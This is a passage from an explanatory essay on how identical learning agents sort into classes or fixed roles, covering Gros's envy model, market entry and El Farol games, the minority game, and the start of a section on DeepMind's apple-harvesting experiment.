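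Gros defends the factor as a simple description of behaviour: satisfied agents stick with what they do, and dissatisfied ones look for alternatives. This is a reasonable rule for how agents search, but a less convincing account of what they receive, because it implies that variety itself relieves envy. The distinction matters for artificial agents because their designers could include comparison with others in the reward without also making low earners explore more.

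Some results come from the interaction of many agents rather than from the formula alone: all low earners arrive at the same mixture, gaps open between groups, and upper-class agents on different options earn equal rewards. The factor does, however, make a stable common mixture possible. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that mixed equilibria of ordinary finite games cannot be both stable and attracting under a broad family of learning rules, which includes the continuous-time form of replicator dynamics. Agents in Gros's lower class can settle on a mixture because their payoffs also depend on their own probabilities.

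Identical agents can end up in separate roles without envy. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), identical learners compete for rewards in different niches, and two specialists in the same niche split its reward. The weaker one eventually moves to an emptier niche. The learners still specialise when the researchers remove the bonus for having a niche, so competition is enough. Agents without envy also divide up the options in Gros's model. With envy, a large group of agents stops specialising.

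### Are the agents doing the best they can?

Gros describes the outcomes as Nash equilibria because they are stable under the learning rule. In an ordinary game, an agent's average reward is linear in the probabilities it assigns to its options, so if all the options in a mixture give the same average reward, no other mixture of them can give a higher one. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) uses this linearity to characterise equilibria. Replicator dynamics stops changing a mixed strategy when its options give the same average reward, so it can be used to find equilibria.

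Envy breaks this link. An agent that picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ incurs an envy penalty proportional to *p*ᵢ each time it does so, so the option's total contribution to the penalty is proportional to *p*ᵢ². Picking the option slightly more often adds penalised choices and also raises the penalty on the existing ones. The learning rule includes only the first effect. A low earner can therefore stop adjusting even when a different mixture would earn it more reward.

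The two-agent example with options worth 1 and 0.8 shows the size of the error. At an ε of 0.6, the second agent settles on choosing *a* about 18% of the time, with an average reward of 0.67. It would get 0.71 by choosing *a* a little over 40% of the time while the first agent kept the same strategy, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. At an ε of 0.4, the rule keeps the second agent on *b* all the time, with a reward of 0.71, though choosing *a* 20% of the time would raise the reward to 0.74.

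Part of this gain arises because the second agent lowers the mean by crowding the first. Agents in a large population might reasonably ignore their own effect on the mean. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) studies equilibria in which they do, called Wardrop equilibria, and shows that their distance from Nash equilibria has a bound that shrinks as the population grows. But the two-agent outcome isn't a Wardrop equilibrium either. When ε is 0.6 and the mean is held fixed, the second agent could still raise its reward from 0.67 to about 0.69 by choosing *a* one third of the time.

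The 20/80 outcome is much closer to an equilibrium. An upper-class agent is already doing its best, because moving to any other option would cut its income from 0.72 to 0.42 or less. A lower-class agent's best reply to the others is a flatter mixture, halfway between the common strategy and an even spread over the same options. By a rough calculation, switching to it would raise the agent's reward of 0.42 by only about 0.0002. The two-class state is therefore very close to an equilibrium when the lower class spreads over many options. The states at lower envy are more doubtful, because some agents there mix over only a few options. The exact boundaries of 0.6 and 0.75 are also doubtful, because agents that fully maximised their reward might start mixing at lower levels of envy.

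In the original model, the reward depends on its own logarithm, so a single strategy can have more than one consistent reward. With an income of 0.72 and the mean at 0.607, an upper-class agent's reward could be either 1.37 or 0.42. Repeated updating moves towards 1.37 and away from 0.42, so the simulation settles on the larger value, but the strategies alone don't determine it. A lower-class agent that committed to one option would have no consistent reward, because its income would be below the minimum of about 0.58 that the equation requires. The 2022 version removes this problem by comparing incomes, but it keeps the mismatch between the learning rule and the best reply. Gros checked the 2022 outcomes by disturbing the strategies slightly, but this shows only that the learning rule is stable at those outcomes.

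*Correction to 'Self-induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents'* (Gros, 2020), published four months after the original paper, calls the derivation of the two-class state "not fully consistent" and replaces the argument behind R_L = R_mean × exp(−κ/ε). Gros now requires that an upper-class agent visiting an option for the first time get no more than a lower-class agent gets there. Growing envy narrows the difference until the two payoffs are equal, which gives the same relation as before. Like the original argument, the new one imposes a stronger condition than a Nash equilibrium does, so the simulations remain the best evidence for the relation.

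### Can policy change a class society?

Given κ, ε and the class sizes, the rewards in Gros's formulas do not depend on the values of the options. From this, Gros infers in the 2020 paper that policymakers lose some of their tools when a society splits into classes, and that such societies are "intrinsically resistant" to outside influence. The press release from Goethe University, where Gros works, says more cautiously that the class society is beyond political control "to a certain degree".

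The formulas give little reason to think that the two-class structure strongly resists policy, because policy can change the class sizes. Suppose a government added 0.1 to the value of every option in the 20/80 society. The lower class would spread over the options as before, and both classes' incomes would rise by the full 0.1, from 0.42 to 0.52 for the lower class and from 0.72 to 0.82 for the upper class. By Gros's approximate formula for class size, the upper class would also grow from 20 agents to about 36.

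Reducing the effects of crowding would help even more. The gap between the two incomes is about equal to κ, so halving κ to 0.15 would halve the gap and raise lower-class income to about 0.63. Doubling the number of options over the same range of quality would probably end the class split at this level of envy, according to Gros's rough criterion for where the transition occurs. A policymaker who could only rearrange the values of the options would have less influence, but might still change the class sizes.

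The conclusion also assumes that the model describes human societies. The 2020 paper calls this unclear and suggests that, if it does, Western societies are probably still below the transition. The 2022 paper says they may be above it, based on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or reject the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. People rarely accept less than 40%, which implies an ε of about 1.75 times the sum at stake. Scaled up to the 2022 model, this gives about 5.25, well inside the range where classes form. But a responder can only accept or reject, and Gros treats either choice as a pure strategy. The game may show how much people dislike getting less than others, but it can't show whether that dislike makes them spread their choices, which is the assumption that produces the classes.

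*Productivity or privilege* (Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson, 2024) examines how people behave when classes already exist. The experimenters gave some players 120 tokens and others 80, then grouped players by how much they contributed to a shared pot. The poorer players could reach better-paying groups by contributing more, and they contributed a lot. The richer players contributed just enough to stay above them. Both classes responded quickly to their incentives, and the accompanying theory predicts that less inequality or more mobility would make the whole society more productive. Because the experimenters assigned the classes, the study doesn't test how Gros's classes form, but it found no sign that a class structure makes people unresponsive to policy.

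In the press release, Gros also says that the results make striving for a communist society seem unrealistic. In the simulations, the unstable state was one in which every agent uses the same mixed strategy. That condition is much stricter than equal incomes, because agents could hold different roles and still earn the same through transfers or by taking turns, neither of which Gros's simulations include.

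## Market entry and the El Farol bar: learners who always go or never go

Gros's classes form because agents compare their rewards. Agents in the market entry game care only about their own payoffs, but several common learning rules still lead some of them to enter every time and the others never to enter. Economists call this split "sorting". It can leave rewards almost equal or far apart, depending on the game's payoffs.

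### The game and its equilibria

If *m* of the *N* agents enter the market, the payoffs are:

- staying out: *v*
- entering: *v* + *r*(*c* − *m*)

Here *c* is the market's capacity, and *r* is the amount by which each additional entrant reduces every entrant's payoff. Entering gives an agent a higher payoff than staying out only if the number of entrants, including that agent, is below *c*.

Duffy and Hopkins's experiment had six players, with *v* = $8, *r* = $2 and *c* = 2.1. A lone entrant earns $10.20, two earn $8.20 each and three earn $6.20 each, while staying out pays $8. In a pure equilibrium, exactly two players enter. Either would earn 20 cents less by staying out, and a third entrant would earn $1.80 less than by staying out. Any two of the six can be the entrants, so there are 15 such equilibria.

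The fractional capacity of 2.1 was chosen so that every pure equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by switching. When capacity is a whole number, as in the earlier example with ten agents and four places, some agents earn the same whether they enter or not, and the game has infinitely many equilibria.

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every player enters with the same probability *p*. A player is indifferent between the options when the expected number of entrants, counting itself, equals the capacity:

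1 + (*N* − 1)*p* = *c*, so *p* = (*c* − 1) / (*N* − 1) = 1.1 / 5 = 0.22

In other equilibria, *j* players always enter, *k* never do, and each of the rest enters with probability (*c* − 1 − *j*) / (*N* − *j* − *k* − 1). If two of the six players always stay out and nobody always enters, the other four each enter with probability 1.1 / 3, or 0.367. The table compares four of the equilibria.

| Always enter | Never enter | Mix | Average entrants | Average rewards |
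|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | none | 2 | $8.20 for entrants, $8.00 for the rest |
| none | none | 6, at 22% | 1.32 | $8.00 each |
| none | 2 | 4, at 36.7% | 1.47 | $8.00 each |
| 1 | 3 | 2, at 10% | 1.2 | $9.80 for the permanent entrant, $8.00 for the rest |

The most unequal rewards here come from a partly mixed equilibrium, in which one player always enters and two others occasionally join. In the symmetric equilibrium, competition leaves everyone with only what they would have earned by staying out. Compared with that, the pure equilibrium makes two players slightly better off and nobody worse off. All six would do better still by taking turns as the only entrant, earning about $8.37 each on average.

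### Why learners leave the mixed equilibria

Duffy and Hopkins first analysed the simple reinforcement rule described earlier, in which an agent keeps a running score for each option. They showed that the agents' expected movements closely follow the replicator dynamics. For this game, if *y*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* enters, the equation is:

rate of change of *y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ) × *r*(*c* − 1 − sum of the other agents' probabilities)

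The part after the multiplication sign is the expected gain from entering instead of staying out. The part before the sign slows the change as the agent approaches a pure strategy.

With two agents, *r* = 2 and *c* = 1.5, each agent enters half the time in the symmetric equilibrium. If chance raises the first agent's probability of entering to 0.6, the second agent's gain from entering becomes 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.2, so it starts to enter less often. Once the second agent's probability has fallen to 0.4, the first agent's gain from entering is +0.2, so it enters more often. This continues until one agent always enters and the other never does.

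If both agents had moved up to 0.6 together, both would have found the market too crowded and moved back. The symmetric equilibrium is a saddle point because learning corrects errors the agents share but enlarges differences between them.

Near the symmetric equilibrium, the equation implies that a shared error shrinks *N* − 1 times as fast as a difference between agents grows, which is five times as fast for six agents and 99 times for a hundred. A group can therefore reach about the right number of entrants long before its members settle into roles. This fits a puzzling result from earlier experiments, where average entry looked much like an equilibrium but individual behaviour did not.

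The proof for larger groups uses the matrix that describes small movements around an equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, changing an agent's own probability of entering doesn't change its gain from entering, so every entry on the matrix's diagonal is zero. The growth rates of all possible deviations add up to the sum of that diagonal, which is zero, so if some deviations shrink, others must grow. The same argument applies to the mixing agents in an equilibrium where the others always or never enter.

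Duffy and Hopkins also ruled out endless cycling, which instability alone would not do, by finding a quantity that keeps rising until the agents stop learning. Perfectly identical agents following the replicator equation could still reach the symmetric equilibrium, but reinforcement learners choose at random, and the chance that they stay exactly on the path to it is zero. When capacity is not a whole number, reinforcement learners end up in a pure equilibrium with probability one.

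This pattern extends well beyond market entry. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* cites a general theorem that a state is stable and attracting under replicator dynamics if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) proved a similar equivalence for a broad family of learning algorithms, even when agents have noisy information or see only their own payoffs.

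The probability-one result describes the very long run. Reinforcement learners take smaller steps as their scores build up, and a safe payoff of $8 a round builds them up quickly. By a rough calculation from the equation for six players, a small difference near the symmetric equilibrium at round 10 would not double until about round 100 million. Early luck probably matters more in runs of ordinary length, because a single payoff can change an agent's behaviour a lot while its scores are still low.

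Agents learn faster under stochastic fictitious play, the second rule that Duffy and Hopkins studied. After each round, an agent also works out what the other option would have paid and adds that to the option's score. It then usually picks the option with the higher score, but its choice is always partly random. If the randomness is low enough, these agents also split into some that nearly always enter and others that nearly always stay out. In the six-player game, the symmetric state becomes unstable when a $1 advantage leads an agent to favour the better option by more than about 13 to 1. At the level of randomness that Duffy and Hopkins treat as typical, the odds are about 150 to 1.

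### Six people and two places

To see whether people would sort in a reasonable time, Duffy and Hopkins recruited 54 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students played in nine groups of six, for 100 rounds each. There were three groups in each of three conditions:

- **Limited information:** players saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were in a game with other people.
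- **Aggregate information:** players knew the payoff formula and learned after each round how many had entered.
- **Full information:** players also saw what each of the others had done, listed by player number.

With full information, two of the three groups had sorted perfectly by the end, with two players who always entered and four who never did. One group settled into this pattern in round 54 and the other in round 85. The third group kept to it only from round 63 to round 69. In that group's last ten rounds, one player always entered, three never did, and the other two entered 70% and 30% of the time.

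With limited information, sorting was slow and incomplete. In the last ten rounds, three or four players in each group stayed out at least 90% of the time, while one or two entered more than half the time. Knowing the payoff formula and the number of entrants did not help. In one group with aggregate information, an average of three players still entered in the last ten rounds, which cut the average payoff to $6.70.

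Duffy and Hopkins measured sorting with the Gini coefficient for entries, which is 0.667 when two of the six players make all the entries. In the last ten rounds, it averaged 0.650 with full information, 0.616 with limited information and 0.496 with aggregate information. The exact ranking is uncertain because each condition had only three groups, but no group without full information stayed in a pure equilibrium until the end, while some with it did.

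Neither learning model predicts that seeing individual choices will matter, since payoffs depend only on the number of entrants. It may matter because a player who sees the same two people enter every round knows those places are taken, while a player who sees only the total can't tell whether the pair has changed. Players may also have entered repeatedly to put others off, but Duffy and Hopkins found only one clear case, in the group that sorted first. Three players there competed for the two places, all three averaged $6.20 in rounds 31 to 40, and one eventually gave up.

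The contest was a poor investment. Each contestant earned $6.20 a round for ten rounds, $18 less in total than they would have earned by staying out. A permanent entrant earns only 20 cents a round more than someone who stays out, so recovering the loss would take 90 rounds, and only 60 remained.

Once a group had sorted, entrants earned $8.20 a round and everyone else earned $8.00, so opposite roles brought nearly equal rewards. The Gini coefficient is below 0.01 for rewards, compared with 0.667 for entries by the same formula. Learning cost the players more than this difference in rewards. Over all 100 rounds, every group averaged between $7.47 and $7.85 per player per round, less than the $8.00 its members would have earned by never entering.

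Duffy and Hopkins deliberately kept the two payoffs close by setting the capacity just above a whole number. With a capacity of 2.9, two players would still enter in a pure equilibrium, but they would earn $9.80 each and the others $8.00. In general, the gap is *r* times the fractional part of the capacity, so it is always smaller than the effect of one additional entrant.

### The El Farol bar

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur presented a related problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. A hundred people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. Arthur explains in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that no forecast can work for everyone, because everyone would go if they all predicted a quiet night, and nobody would go if they all predicted a crowd.

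Arthur's agents each had a set of forecasting methods and used whichever had recently been most accurate. In the simulations, average attendance settled near 60, while the mix of forecasts in use kept changing. Physicists later simplified the problem into the minority game, and researchers have since tried it with language-model agents.

An average attendance near 60 is weak evidence of sophisticated learning. Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003), in *Shedding light on El Farol*, call convergence to this average trivial and say it requires no intelligence from the agents. The average also provides little information about individual roles, since it is 60 whether everyone goes six nights out of ten or the same 60 people go every week.

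Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, studied which of these outcomes reinforcement learners reach. An agent gets *G* for an uncrowded evening at the bar, *S* for staying home and *B* for a crowded evening, with *G* > *S* > *B*. One extra person can therefore cut the payoff from *G* to *B* for everyone at the bar, whereas in the market game the payoff falls gradually as more agents enter.

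Whitehead proved that agents using the same basic reinforcement rule as in the market game end up in a pure equilibrium with probability one. They divide into those who "invariably go to the bar and those who almost never do". Because the payoff drops sharply, everyone in a pure equilibrium strictly prefers their own role, which removes the problem with whole-number capacities. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 60 regulars from 100 people, and the agents' starting scores and early luck influence which of these divisions they reach.

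Whitehead describes two feedback loops. People who go to the bar regularly tend to have a good time and go even more often, while those who go occasionally are more often disappointed and increasingly stay at home.

As in Gros's model without envy, the difference arises because an agent doesn't count toward the crowd it meets. If attendance averages 60, someone who goes 90% of the time meets 59.1 other people on average, while someone who goes 10% of the time meets 59.9. The regular is therefore slightly more likely to find the bar uncrowded. The difference is less than one person in a hundred, but learning can amplify it. The same advantage makes agents' behavior diverge in the market game.

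Regulars and abstainers can have very different rewards here, unlike in Duffy and Hopkins's experiment. The gap is *G* − *S*, which can be any size. If a good night out pays 1, staying at home 0 and a crowded night −1, then after sorting the 60 regulars get 1 each and the 40 abstainers get nothing.

### Learners who all keep going some of the time

Some simulations of the same bar produced no regulars. Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, gave 100 agents the payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 and counted the bar as crowded above 60. They compared several learning rules, three of which show how much the outcome depends on how agents evaluate a night out.

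In ordinary fictitious play, each agent tracks how often the bar has been uncrowded and goes if it has been uncrowded more than half the time. All the agents see the same record, so they make the same decision, and the bar swings between full and empty.

In a conditional version, each agent counts only the nights on which it went. Attendance settled at exactly 60, and every agent ended up either always going or never going. The rule creates abstainers rather crudely, because an agent that stays at home learns nothing new about the bar. Once its record falls below one half, it never goes again, even if the bar later doubles in size.

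The third type was a no-regret learner. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the best single option. A no-regret rule ensures that the agent's average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below. Farago and colleagues used a rule that multiplies an option's weight by a little more than 1 after a good result and a little less than 1 after a bad one. It updates the weights of both options every night, including the one the agent did not choose.

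These agents stayed close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each going about 60% of the time. In Greenwald's thesis, their probabilities of going ranged from 0.577 to 0.629, and from 0.596 to 0.608 when the learning steps were a tenth as large. They also adjusted when the capacity changed from 60 to 40 and then to 80.

Attendance averaged 60.04, with a reported variance of 5.11, though that figure looks like a standard deviation. If 100 people each go independently with 60% probability, attendance has a standard deviation of 4.9 and a variance of 24. The agents therefore seem to have coordinated no better than if they had chosen independently at random.

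When all hundred agents go 60% of the time, the outcome is fair but wasteful. The bar is overcrowded about half the time, and the bad nights nearly cancel out the good ones. Farago and colleagues calculate that the agents' expected total payoff is only 0.5, and that it would be 47.8 if they all went half the time, although each would then want to go more often. When the same 60 agents always go, the total is 60. The other 40 get nothing, but they would get almost nothing under the fair outcome too.

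### What decides whether learners sort

Regret does not explain the difference between these results. In a pure equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching to another option, so sorted agents have no regrets either. Flokas and colleagues proved that mixed equilibria are not stable under a family of no-regret rules that includes weight updates much like these. The bar simulations seem at first to contradict that result.

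Farago and colleagues' formula for the payoff of the unchosen option appears to resolve the conflict. Suppose exactly 60 people go one night. An agent that stayed at home records a payoff of 1 for going, but its payoff would have been −1, because it would have been the 61st person there. The formula uses actual attendance without adding the agent itself, so all 100 agents record the same payoffs, whether they went or not. Agents that start with equal weights therefore always have equal probabilities of going. Even if they start with different weights, nothing makes the differences grow.

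The rule therefore leaves out the small advantage that separates regulars from occasional visitors. The version of fictitious play that Duffy and Hopkins study includes it, because an agent that stayed out adds itself to the number of entrants before calculating the payoff from entering. This version is also gradual and somewhat random and uses information about both options, yet its agents sort into those that always enter and those that never do. Flokas and colleagues' theorem likewise concerns agents that learn from the payoffs they would really have received, so the simulations don't contradict it.

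Agents' behavior depends on how they learn as well as on the information they share. In ordinary fictitious play, all the agents see the same record, and a small change in it can move everyone from staying at home to going. The no-regret agents also share a record, but they change their probabilities only slightly each night, which keeps attendance near capacity. Even gradual rules can fail to settle. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, cite a proof by Palaiopanos and colleagues that an exponential weight update can cycle or become chaotic with only two players.

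Agents that learn only from their own experience can develop different records, and continued experimentation then affects whether their roles last. Greenwald also simulated no-regret learners that found out about the bar only when they went. When they learned quickly, some stopped going, others went every time, and the rest adjusted to the places that remained. The split did not last, because the agents kept trying both options and those in fixed roles eventually discovered that they could do better by changing. Greenwald reports that all the agents go equally often in the long run, which could mean either that everyone returns to mixing or that agents take long turns in different roles.

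Designers who want learners to reach the symmetric equilibrium can also build that goal into the learning rule. Michou and colleagues do this for games in which every option becomes less rewarding as more agents choose it. They point out that independent learning need not preserve symmetry in such games, and that an earlier convergence proof relied on agents starting alike and seeing identical payoffs. Their method penalizes agents for choosing an option more or less often than the average agent does. Agents estimate the average from the number of others they meet at the options they choose, so they don't need to communicate.

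The penalty acts on the differences between agents that make a mixed equilibrium a saddle point. When costs rise steadily with crowding, the penalty has to be stronger than the cost that one additional user imposes. The differences then shrink instead of growing. Michou and colleagues proved that if all agents use the method, they converge to the symmetric equilibrium from any starting point.

An agent using this method can do badly when others don't use it. Suppose two agents choose between two identical links, and each agent loses 1 if it is alone on its link and 2 if it shares. If one agent always uses the first link, the other should always use the second. But with a penalty strength of 2, the learner still picks the occupied link half the time, because the method pulls it toward the average of the two agents' behavior. It loses an avoidable 0.5 per round on average, however long it learns.

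## The minority game: agents that settle and agents that keep switching

In the minority game, an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Challet and Zhang introduced the game in 1997 as a simplification of the El Farol problem, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. Neither side is a safe choice, as staying at home is in the El Farol problem, and in every round more than half of the agents lose.

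Suppose 101 agents choose sides directly. Any split of 50 to 51 is a Nash equilibrium, because a loser who switched would make the other side larger and still lose. The same 50 agents could win every round. In other equilibria, 50 agents always go left, 50 always go right and the last one chooses at random. The last agent always loses, because whichever side it picks becomes the larger one. Kets (2007), in *The Minority Game*, reports that only the equilibria in which at most one agent chooses at random are stable under replicator dynamics.

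Challet and Zhang's agents choose less directly. Each remembers which side won in the last few rounds and holds a few lookup tables, drawn at random before play begins. A table gives one side for every possible history. With a memory of two rounds, an agent might hold these two:

| Last two winning sides | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | right | right |
| left, right | left | right |
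| right, left | right | left |
| right, right | left | left |

After each round, the agent gives a point to every table that would have picked the winning side, including tables it did not use. In the next round, it uses the table with the most points and breaks ties at random. A memory of *M* rounds allows 2^*M* histories and 2^(2^*M*) tables, so five rounds give 32 histories and more than four billion tables.

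### Frozen and fickle agents

Some agents end up using one table for good. Challet and Marsili call them frozen in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*. One of a frozen agent's tables gains points faster than the other, so its lead keeps growing. The remaining agents keep switching because neither table stays ahead. Kets stresses that a frozen agent does not always pick the same side. An agent frozen on Table 1 goes right after two wins for the left and left after two wins for the right. Only two possible tables give the same side after every history, out of 16 with a memory of two rounds and about four billion with a memory of five.

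The agents that keep switching, usually called fickle, do so because of a flaw in how they award points. Suppose an agent is one of 51 that went left and lost. It gives a point to its other table if that table would have picked right. But if the agent had gone right, it would have been one of 51 there and lost anyway. The table in use never gets such undeserved points, so each table tends to look better while the agent is using the other one. An agent freezes only if one of its tables is good enough to stay ahead despite this handicap.

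A table can have such an advantage because an agent's two tables agree on about half of all histories, and after those histories the agent makes the same choice whichever table it is using. These fixed choices do not cancel out exactly across the population, so one side tends to be more crowded after some histories, and a table that avoids the crowded side can stay ahead. *Diffusion and localization of relative strategy scores in the Minority Game* (2015) points out that a table well suited to the fixed choices is not necessarily the more successful one, because the frozen agents' choices also affect which side is more crowded. When Challet and Marsili gave every agent two exactly opposite tables, which removes the fixed choices, the agents never did better than they would have by tossing coins.

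### The critical value

Whether any agents freeze depends on α, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina calculated a critical value of 0.3374 for agents with two tables each (*Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*). A group of 101 agents is just below it with a memory of five rounds (32/101 = 0.317) and well above it with a memory of six (64/101 = 0.634). According to Yeung and Zhang's *Minority Games* (2008), the group behaves almost the same way if all the agents see the same random signal instead of the past winners.

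Below the critical value of α, no agents are frozen. In very large populations, the frozen share jumps to about 66% at the critical value and then declines as α rises. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina explain the size of the jump. To make the outcome unpredictable, the agents have to balance the two sides after every history, which imposes one condition per history. Each fickle agent contributes one adjustable quantity, the share of the time it uses its first table. At the critical value, the number of fickle agents equals the number of histories, so 33.74% of the population is fickle and the rest is frozen.

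If there are more agents than this for the same number of histories, they can remove every predictable pattern, so no table has a lasting advantage and nobody freezes. With fewer agents, some patterns survive and some agents keep benefiting from them. As α becomes very large, each agent's own effect on its scores outweighs the effect of the patterns, and almost everyone is fickle again.

Above the critical value, the frozen share follows a formula in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, which studies a version where agents update their choice of table less often:

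frozen share = 1 − erf(√(α / (2(1 + *c*))))

Here erf is the error function from statistics, and *c* measures how unevenly agents use their two tables, from 0 if everyone uses both equally to 1 if everyone is frozen. The formula agreed closely with simulations.

Researchers measure efficiency by dividing the average squared gap between the sizes of the two sides by the number of agents. Agents that toss coins score 1, which for 101 agents means a typical gap of about ten. A lower score means less waste, because a smaller gap lets more agents win. The table gives values calculated from the equations for very large populations in which each agent has two lookup tables.

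| Histories per agent (α) | Frozen share | Waste (coin tossing = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 66% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.74 |

Groups are most efficient around the critical value, where the typical gap for 101 agents would be between three and four. The agents achieve this without communicating or trying to help one another.

Well below the critical value, groups do much worse than coin tossers because there are so few histories that many agents hold similar tables and move together. Yeung and Zhang describe a resulting cycle: a side that wins after a given history tends to lose the next time that history occurs. The typical gap then grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas with coin tossing it grows only with the square root of that number. Agents can reduce this waste by sometimes using a lower-scoring table, which stops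 them all from reacting at once. Kets notes that above the critical value, such randomness doesn't change the waste.

### Frozen agents earn more

Frozen agents earn more than fickle ones on average. Challet, Marsili and Zhang derived this in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* for a version in which each winner gains, and each loser loses, an amount equal to the gap between the sides. They confirmed it in simulations with α at 0.5 and a memory of six rounds.

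The formula has three parts. All agents lose a little because their fixed choices add to the crowd. Frozen agents also gain from the patterns they exploit with their table. Fickle agents instead lose about ½(1 − *m*²) per round from switching, where *m* is the difference between the shares of time they spend on their two tables. An agent that divides its time equally loses about 0.5 per round from switching, while one that uses a single table 90% of the time loses about 0.18.

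For a very large population at α = 0.5, these formulas imply that frozen agents roughly break even, at about +0.01 per round, while fickle agents lose about 0.43. If everyone tossed coins, each agent would lose 1. Both groups therefore do better than under the equal outcome, as in the 10/6 game, but the frozen agents get most of the improvement.

Challet and Zhang had already found in the original simulations that agents who switched tables more often tended to win less. In a run with 1,001 agents, a memory of ten rounds and five tables each, the gap between the richest and poorest agents grew steadily. Frozen agents probably didn't cause this, because α was only 1.02, below the critical value of about 1.84 for five tables (Marsili and colleagues put it at about *S*/2 − 0.66 for *S* tables). Lasting differences in earnings can apparently develop even when every agent keeps switching.

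### Random tables and identical agents

The agents have the same memory, number of tables, scoring rule and payoff function, but different tables. So they are less alike than the agents in Gros's model or the market entry game, which differ only in their starting strategies or early luck.

Above the critical value, differences between the agents' tables determine who freezes. Marsili and colleagues showed that the population then reaches the same final state whatever scores the tables start with, so even an agent with the most favorable starting scores could end up fickle. The draw of the tables has already assigned the roles, so this is not symmetry breaking. But how well a table does depends on which tables the other agents hold.

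This variety also helps the group. When Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst agent with an exact copy of the best, the population filled with copies and became extremely wasteful.

A variant by Johnson and colleagues, which Yeung and Zhang review, comes closer to identical agents. All the agents share one table, which records the side that won the last time each history occurred. Each agent has its own probability of following the table and otherwise does the opposite. If its score falls too low, it moves to a new probability near the old one. In simulations with 10,001 agents, most ended up almost always following the table or almost always opposing it when a win added as much to the score as a loss subtracted. When a win added 3% less than a loss subtracted, they gathered around a probability of one half instead. Agents can therefore split into two groups even when they share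 a table, but a small change in payoffs can prevent the split.

### When agents count their own effect

Agents could correct their scoring by working out what the result would have been if they had used the other table. Marsili and colleagues found that this correction changes the outcome completely, even in a large population, where one agent barely affects the size of the crowd. Every agent then settles on a single table, and together they reach a Nash equilibrium.

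The error matters even in large populations because it always favours the table the agent isn't using. Over many rounds, random fluctuations in the scores average out, but this bias remains. The no-regret learners at the El Farol bar made the same error and also kept mixing.

Agents that account for their own effect also waste less. At α = 1, their estimated waste at equilibrium is about 0.19, compared with 0.35 for ordinary agents. The 0.19 figure is a lower bound, but simulations came close to it. Adding more of these agents doesn't cause the damaging crowds that ordinary agents form below the critical value of α.

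Agents can add a small bonus to the score of the table they are using instead of calculating the hypothetical result exactly. Below the critical value, even a tiny bonus substantially reduces waste, because ordinary agents have a range of equally stable states and the bonus favours those in which agents commit. A larger bonus also raises an individual agent's payoff, up to the size that fully corrects the bias. Above that size, an agent can get stuck with the worse of its tables.

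With the full correction, the game has a huge number of possible equilibria, and the starting scores help determine which one the agents reach. Symmetry breaking returns because chance differences at the start can decide which table an agent settles on. Frozen agents no longer have an advantage over fickle ones, since no agent is fickle, but agents may still earn different amounts in equilibrium.

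### People who stick and people who switch

Kets reviews experiments on minority and route-choice games. In these, as in the market entry game, average behaviour quickly came close to equilibrium, but individuals kept switching between options. In a route-choice experiment by Selten and colleagues, some people changed roads after meeting congestion, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to change.

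Someone who follows either rule throughout is like a frozen agent, even if they change roads often. Counting how often people switch roads therefore can't show whether they have settled on a rule. Selten and colleagues could not classify 42% of their participants by the rules they used, so it is unclear how many people behave like either type of agent. Kets argues that the minority game explains the continuing fluctuations better than standard learning models, which predict that people will settle on fixed sides. But slow learning could produce similar fluctuations in a short experiment. The first of Duffy and Hopkins's groups to sort into fixed sides took 54 rounds, even with full information.

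Bottazzi and Devetag, whose experiments Kets also describes, found that in the minority game too, players who could see what each of the others had done more often repeated their last choice, especially if it had just won. Unlike in the market game, though, sticking with a side can't keep others away from it. If there are 101 players and 50 commit to each side, the last player loses either way and has no reason to avoid one side more than the other.

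## Territory and rank among deep reinforcement learners

Unlike agents in the minority game, deep reinforcement learners in two experiments learned to make rivals stay away or back down. These learners choose actions with neural networks, which they adjust according to the rewards they get. The agents in each experiment had the same abilities and each collected its own rewards, but some gained a territory or rank that others lacked.

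### Apples and a time-out beam

The older experiment comes from the AI company DeepMind. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents on a grid with patches of apples. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. The map resets after each 1,000-step episode, but the agents keep what they have learned.

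Apples grow back faster when there are others nearby. In each step, the chance that an apple reappears in an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

- no apples: 0%
- one or two: 1%
- three or four: 5%
- five or more: 10%

An apple taken from a full patch grows back after about ten steps on average, while one with a single neighbour takes about a hundred. If agents take every apple in an area, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples, but other agents may take the apples that one agent leaves.

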